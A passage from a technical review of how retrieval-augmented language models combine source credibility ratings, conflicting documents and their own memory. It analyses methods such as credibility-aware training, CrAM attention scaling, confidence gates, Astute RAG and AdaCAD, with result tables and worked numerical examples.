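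The training examples used a simpler label. A retrieval program scored how well each document or sentence matched the question, and Pan and colleagues divided the scores into three levels. Neither the date nor the source played any part. They describe a collection of about 15,000 examples, drawn from question answering, reading comprehension and dialogue. (Their itemised list adds up to 27,440, or 14,888 without its largest entry, a set of biomedical questions.)

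GPT-3.5 then received each question with its labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation of how the documents and their credibility led to that answer. These explanations replaced the original answers. Finally, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B to produce the explanation from only the question and the labelled documents.

The table compares the trained models with untrained models of the same family and size that were given the same labels. It shows the share of responses that contained the correct answer on three tests: 2WikiMHQA, which requires several documents; EvolvingTempQA, which mixes current and outdated news; and NewsPollutedQA, with three quarters of the articles fake.

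| Model | 2WikiMHQA, labels only | Trained | EvolvingTempQA, labels only | Trained | NewsPollutedQA, labels only | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.176 | 0.578 | 0.486 | 0.826 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.384 | 0.604 | 0.520 | 0.829 | 0.227 | 0.483 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.268 | 0.540 | 0.679 | 0.835 | 0.315 | 0.613 |

These are large gains, but fine-tuning on thousands of questions can improve a model's answers even if credibility plays no part. To control for this, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the same questions without labels and with the original answers in place of the explanations. When given labels at test time, this control model scored 0.334 on 2WikiMHQA and 0.589 on EvolvingTempQA, compared with 0.578 and 0.826 for the model trained on labels and explanations.

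On the fabricated news, the difference nearly disappeared. The control scored 0.383 against 0.442 when three quarters of the articles were fake, but it was slightly ahead when two thirds were fake (0.477 against 0.465) and when half were (0.481 against 0.473). So for LLaMA-2-7B, most of the gain on the test that best resembles a conflict between good and bad sources came from ordinary question-answering training. The control lacked both the labels and the explanations, so the comparison can't separate their effects on the gains elsewhere.

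Given only the credibility labels and no training, ChatGPT scored higher on this test than the trained LLaMA-2 models of both sizes when half or two thirds of the articles were fake, but the trained Mistral-7B scored higher than ChatGPT at every proportion of fake articles. A prompt that told ChatGPT to analyse each document's content and credibility before answering raised its score on EvolvingTempQA from 0.673 to 0.806, close to the trained models. A stronger model and a better prompt could therefore provide much of the improvement that small models got from training in 2024.

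### What the training teaches

GPT-3.5 was given the correct answer when it wrote the explanations, so it never had to decide which document to rely on. Pan and colleagues chose this procedure because models of the time were poor at making that decision. The explanations therefore justify a known answer, and they may mention credibility in every line even though credibility did not determine the answer.

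The training labels measured relevance, and the most relevant document usually contains the answer. A model can therefore do well in training by learning to look for the answer in text marked "high". Examples with the answer in a document marked "low" would have taught the model when to overrule a label, but Pan and colleagues do not report how common these were.

The same simple rule works on NewsPollutedQA. GPT-3.5 and Qwen wrote its fake articles to support a randomly chosen wrong option, and Pan and colleagues gave those articles low source reliability because they were fabricated. The true article came from an established news site and got high reliability. In one published example, three items about Nikki Haley's supposed withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race are labeled "low", and a report that Mike Pence had withdrawn is labeled "high". A model can answer correctly by copying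 from the report labeled "high", whatever the other three contain. A model could therefore score well on such a test through heuristic reweighting, in which the label has a fixed weight regardless of the claim.

The trained models had seen only relevance labels, but they also made some use of labels based on dates and sources. This suggests that they learned to follow the word "high" whatever it stood for. If so, a developer with good ratings can switch to a new source of ratings without retraining the model, but the model has no basis for detecting a bad rating.

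### Scaling attention

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the model's attention according to the credibility scores, without putting the scores in the text or training the model further. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, each of the model's attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, and a token's weight determines how much it contributes to that head's output. Llama3-8B has 1,024 heads, and CrAM lowers the weights on documents with poor scores in only some of them.

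The first step rescales the credibility scores of the retrieved documents:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

CrAM rescales the documents' credibility scores so that the most credible document gets 1 and the least credible gets 0. Text outside the documents, such as the question, also gets 1. CrAM then multiplies the attention weight on each token by that token's score and normalizes the weights to add up to 1 again.

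Suppose the archive, the blog and the forum have scores of 9, 6 and 5, which are rescaled to 1, 0.25 and 0. One head puts 0.2 of its attention on the question, 0.2 on the archive, 0.2 on the blog and 0.4 on the forum. Multiplying each source's share by its rescaled score, and leaving the question's share unchanged, gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.05 and 0, which add up to 0.45. Dividing each by that total gives 0.44 on the question, 0.44 on the archive, 0.11 on the blog and nothing on the forum.

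The developer must also find out which heads to change. Deng and colleagues used 100 questions, each with several sound documents and one false document that supported a known wrong answer. They measured the probability that the model would give the wrong answer, blocked the false document in a single head, and measured again. If the probability fell from 0.60 to 0.55, that head's effect was 0.05. They averaged the effects over the questions and ranked the heads. They then used another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to include.

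Changing only selected attention heads is worthwhile. When Deng and colleagues changed every head in Llama3-8B instead, its score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 64.4 to 51.5 per cent, slightly worse than when they put the credibility scores in the prompt. The other two models lost much less, between 0.4 and 4.1 points across TriviaQA and a second set of questions.

For the main experiment, each model received four relevant Wikipedia passages and one false article. Deng and colleagues tried ideal scores, 10 for every Wikipedia passage and 1 for every false article, and then scores that GPT-3.5 had estimated. GPT-3.5's scores were reasonable but far from perfect: a randomly chosen sound passage had about an 80 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen false one. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA:

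| Method | Llama2-13B, ideal scores | Llama2-13B, estimated | Llama3-8B, ideal scores | Llama3-8B, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False article present, no scores | 28.0 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Scores in the prompt | 23.1 | 20.5 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Low-scoring documents deleted | 62.5 | 54.4 | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| CrAM | 59.9 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 62.2 |

Perfect credibility scores would lead deletion to remove only the false article, so the ideal figures for deletion are the models' results with the four Wikipedia passages alone. Adding one false article cut Llama2-13B's score by more than half. Including the credibility scores in its prompt lowered its score further, while CrAM recovered nearly all of the loss.

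CrAM's advantage over deletion is much smaller. With perfect scores, the two were level for Llama3-8B, and deletion was ahead for Llama2-13B. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, CrAM scored up to 4.7 points above the result with the four clean passages alone, but the false articles had revealed the correct answers. GPT-3.5 had been told to support a wrong answer "rather than" the correct one, so an article might name Röntgen while denying that he won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Once Deng and colleagues blanked out the correct answers in the false articles, CrAM was within two points of the clean result for all three models on Natural Questions, and up to 4.6 points below it on TriviaQA.

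The case for CrAM over deletion therefore depends on the results with estimated scores, where CrAM beat deletion in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. This supports the argument for keeping doubtful documents, because a wrongly rated passage can still contribute through the attention heads that CrAM doesn't modify.

Deng and colleagues also compared CrAM with the trained Credibility-aware Generation model built on Llama2-13B. CrAM scored higher with one, two or three false articles. The trained model tends to write long answers, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong, but CrAM still scored higher in most cases when any response containing the answer counted as correct.

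The prompt has done better in later comparisons. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on three sets of multi-step reasoning questions, with one false document added to each question. With ideal scores, the prompt beat CrAM in six of the nine cases. With estimated scores, it won seven, tied one and lost one. Llama3-8B reached 48.4 per cent on HotpotQA with ideal scores in the prompt, against 19.3 per cent without scores, so it could clearly use them. The results with estimated scores call for caution, because those reported for the prompt and for deletion are identical to the second decimal place in six of the nine cases, which would be a strange coincidence if the models had received different inputs.

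*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave credibility estimates to three models in two ways, through the prompt and through attention. The prompt version was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, it ran the model several times with different sets of scores and chose the most typical answer, so the extra runs may account for part of its advantage. Developers who can only send text to a model and receive text back can use only the prompt version, because changing attention requires access to the model's internal calculations.

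### Ratings of real news sources

Language models wrote all of these false documents, and the ideal scores were correct by construction, but real disagreements are messier. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the CONFACT dataset from claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. They turned 3,180 claims into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages for 611 of them, and human annotators confirmed a conflict in 287. One claim is that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from the French national team over remarks by President Macron. The Iranian agency Mehr News reported that he had, while the BBC reported that Pogba had called the story fake.

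The answer is "no" for 236 of the 287 questions, so a system that always answers "no" is right 82 per cent of the time. Ge and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that both count equally. They tested small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Mistral, giving each model the five most relevant paragraphs.

Standard systems did badly. When each model judged the paragraphs separately and gave the majority answer, all three were right 83 per cent of the time but had a macro-F1 of only 49, about what always answering "no" would achieve. When Llama answered directly from all five paragraphs, its macro-F1 rose to 64 but its accuracy fell to 70 per cent. Asking the models to reason first, or to look for misleading passages, helped some and hurt others.

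Ge and colleagues then added information about the publishers, some of it from the rating site MBFC. For publishers that MBFC does not cover, a language model searched the web and described their ownership, bias and record of failed fact checks. The table gives the change in macro-F1 on the 287 questions, compared with the same model and prompt style without this information.

| Use of the information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
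|---|---|---|---|
| Delete low-rated sources, MBFC only | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Delete low-rated sources, MBFC and generated | −5.1 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Add credibility to the ranking, MBFC only | −3.4 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| Add credibility to the ranking, MBFC and generated | +0.3 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| Description in the prompt, direct answer, MBFC only | +2.7 | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| Description in the prompt, reasoning first, MBFC only | +0.6 | +3.4 | +4.5 |

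Using credibility before the model reads the documents was mostly useless or harmful. Ge and colleagues suggest that a highly credible source may not have the most relevant evidence, and that deleting documents can remove evidence the model needs for comparison. Describing the sources in the prompt worked better. A description also gives the model more information than a score, because it can include the reason for a poor rating, such as a record of failed fact checks.

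These gains are modest. Llama's largest F1 gain over a matching prompt is just over four points, although the article mentions a ten-point improvement. Only 51 of the 287 questions have "yes" as their answer, so a few changed answers can produce differences of this size. GPT-4o mini gained less than one point. When *ConflictScore* (2026) had gpt-oss-20b judge the trustworthiness of documents before answering questions about common misconceptions, the model's score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

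People also found the task difficult. Four researchers in language technology judged ten claims each and were right about half the time, with or without the publisher descriptions. They often answered "unsure".

### When the score is wrong

If the low-rated forum post quotes an 1898 timetable that lists the town's station, the contributor's general rating of 0.6 is a poor guide to this particular claim. A good method would give more weight to the quotation than to the rating. It would also handle the opposite mistake, where a page that is wrong has a high rating.

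When a credibility rating is added to the prompt as a label, the model still sees the full quotation and can in principle ignore the rating. Ge and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers and found that the model sometimes followed an incorrect rating and sometimes ignored a correct one. One question was whether the British deficit had come down under the Conservatives. The correct answer, supported by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, was yes. But a generated description wrongly presented the site Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and the model adopted that site's wrong answer. In other cases, three poor sources contradicted one authoritative source, and the model often sided with the three despite having the correct ratings.

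Training makes a model follow credibility labels more closely, so a bad label does more harm. Pan and colleagues replaced the retrieval program's labels with perfect ones that marked exactly the documents containing the evidence. Their 7B model improved by an average of 14.4 points on three sets of questions, and by 28.6 points on the hardest set. The perfect labels also made the evidence easier to find, so the experiment does not separate that benefit from better judgement.

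Pan and colleagues argue that their method protects useful information in low-rated documents that deletion would lose. But to support this, they compare their trained model, given all the documents, with untrained models given fewer. It is fairer to compare each untrained model's results with labels to its own results with deletion. ChatGPT did better with labels on six of the seven tests. On the seventh, EvolvingTempQA, ChatGPT and every other untrained model did better with deletion. Keeping an outdated article seems to do more harm than good when the question is about the present.

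CrAM gives the model the least opportunity to override a score. The forum post gets zero weight in the selected attention heads because it has the lowest score, regardless of the timetable in it. It would get zero weight even if the three pages had scores of 9.0, 8.9 and 8.8, because these would be rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0. Sources with reliabilities of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 should have nearly equal influence, since their log-odds are 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0. The rule also suppresses the lowest-scoring document when every document is sound, unless all the scores are equal, in which case the formula divides by zero. The loss from using estimated scores was only 2.2 points for Llama3-8B on TriviaQA, but 8.5 points for Llama2-13B on Natural Questions.

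None of the three studies deliberately reversed the ratings. This would be easy to test on NewsPollutedQA by leaving every article unchanged, marking the true one "low" and the fake ones "high", and measuring how far performance falls. A model that only follows labels would get nearly everything wrong, while one that also uses the articles' content or its own prior knowledge would get less wrong. Without this test, the published gains show that the methods can make use of accurate credibility scores, but they are little evidence of whether a model could still answer correctly when the scores are wrong.

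Scoring individual statements might help with sources that are right about one thing and wrong about another. Jiang and colleagues break each document into short factual statements, have a language model rate each one from 0 to 10, and build a chain of reasoning from those that are both relevant and credible. The forum post's remark about the timetable could then score highly even if the rest of the post is wrong. With Llama3-8B and ideal scores, their better variant reached 55.1 per cent on HotpotQA, compared with 48.4 per cent for putting document scores in the prompt. With estimated scores, the best result was 40.3 per cent, compared with 38.5 per cent for document scores, and the variant that had done best with ideal scores fell to 32.3 per cent.

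The estimated scores also have a weakness that finer division cannot remove. Jiang and colleagues use a language model to rate statements by whether the people, places and relations in them are genuine, and Deng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to rate documents from its internal knowledge. Such scores measure agreement with a model's memory more than the reliability of a source, so using them risks counting memory twice. Documents that correct a common mistake or report something new are the most likely to be underrated.

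## Using the model's own confidence to choose between memory and documents

Even an accurate rating of a source doesn't measure how reliable the model's memory is. Suppose a model answers from memory that a town's station opened in 1895, but the search returns a single page that gives 1902. A confidence gate is a rule that uses the model's confidence to choose between the two. It keeps 1895 if the confidence is high enough and otherwise adopts 1902. This makes sense only if the model's high-confidence answers are usually right.

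### Measuring confidence

Of the three measures that Kim and colleagues used, token probability requires access to the probabilities that the model gives each token, while repeated sampling and stated confidence do not. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4). Some methods use a per-token average instead (here 0.6, the square root of 0.36), because multiplying makes long answers look doubtful merely for being long. Stated confidence takes the least compute of the three measures.

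To check calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. If a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

A gate needs a confidence score that has a small calibration error and is also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence. This model is perfectly calibrated, but a gate would treat all its answers alike.

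No confidence measure is best in all cases. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), asking a model to rate its confidence as a number can work better than using token probabilities if the model was trained on human feedback, because that training may make the probabilities less well calibrated. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that in small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated confidence is near the maximum more than 90 per cent of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong, and that token probabilities separate good answers from bad ones much better.

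Calibration also varies among larger models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence.

Training can reduce the calibration error of a model's confidence, but proportionally less on unfamiliar kinds of question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines agreement with stated confidence by taking the most common of several answers and averaging the confidence stated with it. Training cut the calibration error of this method from 17.6 to 9.7 points on the kinds of question used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other kinds.

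### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested how models handle documents that are wrong by different amounts. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with variants that ranged from plausible to comical.

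When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. The reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o adopted the document's dose when it was 30 or 45 mg, but stayed at 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. It could reject an absurd dose, but it accepted one that was 50% too high.

Models followed a document less often when its value was further from the truth or when their own answer had a high probability, but they still often followed wrong documents. When its memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90 per cent of the time.

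Wu and colleagues then tried a simple gate. The model answers once without the document and once with it, and the gate keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. For example, if the model gives 1895 from memory with an average probability of 0.80, and 1902 after reading the document with an average probability of 0.93, the gate chooses 1902.

But nearly all answers based on a document have high probabilities, because copying a date from a page is easy. The 0.93 measures how sure the model is of what to write, which may be only weakly related to whether the page is right. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore separates confidence in the choice of source from confidence in generating the answer.

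Wu and colleagues fixed this by comparing each probability's percentile among answers from the same source. Probabilities for answers from memory are spread almost evenly, so 0.80 is higher than about 80 per cent of them. If 0.93 is higher than only 30 per cent of the probabilities for document-based answers, the method now chooses 1895, the answer from memory, because its percentile is higher.

The table shows GPT-4o's results on conflicts in which either the document or the model's memory was right, but not both. The two kinds of conflict count equally.

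| Rule | Correct | Followed a wrong document | Kept a wrong memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Compare probabilities | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| Compare percentiles | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |

The scores clearly contain information, because switching to memory at random, until the model kept a wrong memory equally often, would have given only 57.5 per cent correct answers. But the benefit depends on the equal mix of conflicts where the document is right and where it is wrong. For every 100 conflicts in which the document is wrong, comparing percentiles stops the model from following it in about 39. For every 100 in which the document is right, it makes the model keep a wrong memory in about 13 more. Comparing percentiles therefore does more harm than good if the document is wrong in fewer than about a quarter of these conflicts.

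A percentile also doesn't measure the probability that an answer is right. When GPT-4o answered the questions about years from memory, its average token probability was 0.77 and 54 per cent of its answers were correct. For Llama 3 the figures were 0.72 and 16 per cent. Some gap is expected because a per-token average can exceed the probability of the whole answer, but that doesn't explain why the gap is so much larger for Llama 3. A score of 0.80 for 1895 is therefore decent evidence for that year when it comes from GPT-4o, but very little evidence when it comes from Llama 3.

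Newer models still have this problem. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) placed one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as a claim that the wrong person had directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. The prompt did not ask them to judge the sentence, so they may have taken it as a premise. When they first answered from memory and then saw the sentence as a new source that disagreed, the rates dropped to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent. In this second setup, all five models tested kept their own answers more often when the facts were about popular subjects. It is therefore better for a gate to get the model's own answer before the model reads anything.

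### A fixed rule or the model's own judgement

Huang and colleagues asked whether to use a rule at all to choose between the model's memory and a document. They tested each question once with a correct document and once with an incorrect one. Some of the incorrect documents were real Reddit posts with factual mistakes, and language models wrote most of the others.

Their best simple rule keeps the answer from memory if its probability is above 0.5 and otherwise uses the document's answer. The alternative is to let the model choose. In one version, the prompt warns that the document may be wrong and asks for an answer. In another, the model writes down both answers, reviews facts from memory that support its own, checks the document against them and then chooses. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over correct and incorrect documents.

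| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the document | 51.7% | 53.9% | 51.0% |
| Answer from memory | 59.0% | 70.8% | 47.4% |
| Fixed rule | 66.9% | 74.3% | 58.7% |
| Model's judgement, better version | 69.5% | 78.1% | 55.7% |

The stronger models did better with their own judgement than with the rule, but the weakest did worse. When the document and the model's memory are both wrong, choosing between them cannot give the right answer, so GPT-4o could have reached at most about 85 per cent. Its own judgement closed most of the gap between 54 per cent and that limit.

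When Llama answered incorrectly, it had often recalled the right facts but failed to use them. Asked which city Richard Daley had led as mayor for 21 years, it stated that he was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976. It then chose Philadelphia because the false document was detailed and seemed well informed.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama to reason better about whether to trust its memory or the document. For each question, they had it write one line of reasoning after being told which answer was correct and another after being told the opposite, then trained it to prefer the first. Its score rose to 62.4 per cent, from 53.5 per cent when it reasoned in writing without this training, with smaller gains on two sets of questions not used in training. A fixed rule with recalibrated confidence and a tuned threshold reached 60.8 per cent, so most of the improvement was available without any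 reasoning.

The confidence threshold for using memory should depend on how often the documents are right. With two possible answers, the model should answer from memory when its memory is more likely to be right than the document. A threshold of 0.5 suits an experiment in which half the documents are wrong. If the documents are right nine times in ten, the threshold should be 0.9, and the model should use the document even if its memory is right 80 per cent of the time. Tuning the threshold on an artificial half-and-half mix fits it to that mix, which may not match the documents the model retrieves in use.

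### Writing the memory down

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a three-step method that turns the model's memory into another passage, which the model can compare with the retrieved ones.

1. **Recall.** Before reading the documents, the model writes a passage with what it knows about the question. The prompt stresses accuracy, and the model may write nothing if it has no reliable information. In the main experiments it could write at most one passage, and wrote 0.69 on average.
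2. **Group.** The model receives its own passage and the retrieved ones, each labelled as memory or external. It puts passages that agree into the same group, separates those that conflict and sets aside irrelevant ones. It can repeat this step to refine the groups.
3. **Answer.** The model proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups are, and returns the best answer. It can consider where the passages came from, how many agree and how thorough they are.

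One question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage named Zachary Levi, and so did one retrieved passage. Four others named Jason Lee, and five were irrelevant. The model gave Lee 95 per cent confidence and Levi 25 per cent, and correctly answered Lee.

Those numbers for the two rival answers add up to 120 per cent, so they cannot both be probabilities. They rank the groups, which is enough for the method to choose one, but a developer should not use them in Bayes' rule.

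Wang, Wan and colleagues tested Astute RAG on about 1,000 questions, with ten web passages for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 61.7 per cent correctly with it, compared with 55.5 per cent with ordinary RAG and 58.8 per cent with the best competing method. In conflicts where only one of memory and retrieval led to the right answer, memory was right 47.4 per cent of the time, so always trusting the same source would have been right about half the time. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80 per cent of these conflicts. It also correctly answered some questions that both memory and ordinary RAG got wrong, which a gate that picks one of their answers cannot do.

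Removing the source labels lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score only slightly, from 59.2 to 58.6 per cent. Most of the gain must therefore come from the recalled passage, the grouping or the comparison, but the experiment does not separate their effects. It also does not show that the model's confidence produced the gain, since a group can also win because it has more passages.

### Adjusting the weight token by token

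Other methods intervene in decoding, the stage at which the model chooses each token. An earlier method called context-aware decoding (CAD) computes the next token's probability with the document, p(with), and without it, p(without), and gives each token a score of

p(with) × [p(with) / p(without)]^α.

Dividing by the total turns the scores back into probabilities. Tokens that the document made more likely get a further boost, and α sets its size. CAD uses the same α for every token, which does damage when there is no conflict to correct. In *AdaCAD* (2024), Wang, Prasad and colleagues set α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

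α = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

P is the distribution without the document, Q is the distribution with it, and M is their average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, α is 0 when P and Q are the same and 1 when they have no tokens in common.

Suppose each year is one token. From memory, the model gives 1895 a probability of 0.95 and 1902 a probability of 0.05. After it reads the page, these become 0.55 and 0.45, so it would still answer 1895. The divergence is 0.17. The score for 1895 is 0.55 × (0.55/0.95)^0.17, or 0.50, and the score for 1902 is 0.45 × (0.45/0.05)^0.17, or 0.66. Dividing the scores by their total gives 1902 a probability of 0.57, so the model answers 1902. CAD with α = 1 would have given 1902 a probability of 0.93.

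Across four models and six sets of questions, AdaCAD scored an average of 2.4 points higher than ordinary decoding and 14.2 points higher than CAD. On TriviaQA, where memory and documents mostly agree, CAD lowered Llama3-8B's score from 85.7 to 40.2 per cent, while AdaCAD lowered it only to 82.5. One of the tests replaced the right answer in each document with a wrong one and counted the wrong one as correct. This is a sensible way to measure faithfulness to a document, but it gives a model no credit for answering correctly from memory.

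Using this formula means assuming that a larger conflict calls for more weight on the document. But the divergence measures only how much the two distributions differ, not which one is right. It would still be 0.17 in the example if they were swapped.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested this assumption with GRACE, a set of questions about facts from the database Wikidata. Each question comes with context that is correct, lacks a crucial fact, replaces that fact with a false one, or includes both the true and false versions. When the context was false, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 if Llama-3.1-8B had the right answer in memory and 0.367 if it did not. The weight was somewhat higher for false contexts than for true ones, so AdaCAD pushed the model more strongly towards the false ones.

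When Llama was given a false context for questions it could answer unaided, it answered wrongly 20 per cent of the time with ordinary decoding and 70 per cent with AdaCAD. Ordinary decoding mostly produced no answer in these cases, while AdaCAD answered many of the same questions wrongly. With true contexts, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method.

Later methods use more signals, but not all of them address whether to favour the document or the model's memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) detects conflicts in the model's internal activations and trains the model to pay more attention to the conflicting passages. On one test with altered facts, Qwen3-8B's share of exact matches with the document's answer rose from 64.2 to 94.3 per cent. The method detects conflicts better, but it still follows the document. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes CoCoA, which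 also considers how much the document changes the model's uncertainty and whether it leaves one clear favourite.

Intent-Guided Decoding, from *When Context Misleads* (2026), compares what the model would write if it followed the document strictly with what it would write from memory, then shifts the answer toward whichever it estimates is more reliable. The estimate is based partly on entropy, which is low when one token has most of the probability. This has the same problem with copying, since a false page that gives its date plainly will also produce low entropy.

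### Confident errors and outdated facts

A model that learned a mistake from many pages may be very confident in it, and repeated samples will agree because they all draw on the same memory. Facts that have changed since training are a harder case, because the model's confidence was justified when it learned them. Llama 2, whose training data ends in September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique.

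Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked six models 3,511 questions about who led, coached, chaired or owned something in a given year. They tested whether standard confidence signals could pick out facts that had changed since training. The signals included token probabilities, repeated samples and classifiers that read signs of correctness from the model's internal activations. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the signals ranked them correctly 49 to 57 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Raising the confidence threshold for answering from memory would therefore do little to keep outdated answers out.

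A classifier trained to recognise changed facts ranked them correctly 83 to 95 per cent of the time. It gave higher scores to the same questions in models trained before the change than in models trained after it. The earlier models could not have learned of the change, so the classifier presumably detects signs that a model's information is old or of a kind that tends to change. A developer could use it to decide when to distrust a model's memory, but would need access to the model's activations and labelled examples.

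A model sometimes gives an old fact even though it has learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that four open models did this at rates of 4 to 10 per cent when asked about office-holders. In these cases, the model's confidence in its usual answer is a poor guide even to what it has learned.

A Bayesian would reply that these objections apply only to badly calibrated priors. Suppose the model is 95 per cent sure that Tuchel was the coach when its training ended, and that 30 per cent of coaches from that time are still in their jobs. The probability that he is still the coach is then 0.95 × 0.3, or about 29 per cent. If a page that is right 80 per cent of the time names someone else, that probability falls to 9 per cent. With a prior of 95 per cent, the model would have ended at 83 per cent and kept the outdated answer.

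I find nothing wrong with the reply in principle, but it asks for more than a confidence score.

The developer has to check how often the model's memory is right on each kind of question, and how quickly that kind of fact goes out of date. A railway station's opening date does not change, so the model's confidence is a better guide for that question than for who coaches a football team.

### Choosing one side or combining both

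The update also needs the reliability of the documents, and a gate with a fixed threshold assumes a value for it. Pham Van and Tran show how much this assumption can matter. They score a system by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. On GRACE with Qwen3.5-35B, methods that follow the context scored around 70 when it was true and around −64 when it was false. Astute RAG scored 40 and −8. On these figures, Astute RAG is better when less than about 65 per cent of contexts are true and following the context is better above that, so any rule that ignores this share will be the wrong choice for some values of it.

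Their own system takes the share as an input. The model writes down relevant facts in six separate runs, and a small trained network estimates how likely each fact is to be true, partly from how many runs produced it. A classifier then gives each candidate answer a probability. Its training data had true contexts a quarter of the time, so if the user expects a share π, the system adjusts the odds of any answer that comes from the context:

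new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [0.25/0.75].

If the classifier gives 1902 a probability of 0.4, its odds are 2 to 3. For a user who expects 90 per cent of contexts to be true, the formula multiplies those odds by 27, which gives 18 to 1, or a probability of 95 per cent. The system answers only if its best candidate has a probability above 50 per cent.

When given the share of contexts that were true, the method beat its best competitor on GRACE by 21 to 26 points if that share was half or less. The lead disappeared as the share approached 100 per cent, because following the context is then already right. Results elsewhere were weaker. On ClashEval with Llama, the method beat several decoding methods, but 89 per cent of the documents were false, so a method that ignored the document and often declined to answer did better. The classifier gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers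 that were right 18 per cent of the time. On housing law questions, where the model's memory was poor, the method scored 2.0 with Qwen, while simply reading the context scored 11.4. The formula is exact only if its input probabilities are calibrated, and here the calibration did not carry over to new material.

A gate and a full update often give the same answer. With one document, two possible answers and calibrated probabilities, both choose the answer from the more reliable source. They can differ when there is more evidence. Suppose memory gives 1895 with a probability of 0.8, and two independent pages, each with a reliability of 0.7, give 1902. A gate that compares memory with each page in turn keeps 1895. If those are the only possible years, a full update multiplies the odds for 1902 by 5.4 for the two pages and divides them by 4 for memory, making 1902 slightly more likely, at 58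 per cent.

The two methods can also assign different confidence to the same answer. If memory is right 80 per cent of the time and a single page that contradicts it is right 90 per cent of the time, both methods choose the page. The gate may then report 90 per cent confidence, although the disagreement has reduced the probability that the page is right to 69 per cent. A system that answers only when it is at least 75 per cent sure should give the user both dates instead of choosing one.

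## Agreement between sources and weighted votes

A confidence gate that compares the model's memory with one page at a time ignores the extra evidence from two pages that agree. A weighted vote counts that agreement. The language model extracts an answer from each source, and ordinary code then chooses the answer whose sources have the largest total weight. A page gets no extra votes for being long or forceful. Good weights are hard to find without already knowing the right answers.

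### Majorities and log-odds weights

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows when a majority vote is reliable. It assumes that people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and are all equally likely to be right. If that probability is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each voter has a 0.6 probability of being right, the majority is correct 65 per cent of the time with three voters and 98 per cent of the time with 101. If the probability is below one half, such as 0.4, the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong.

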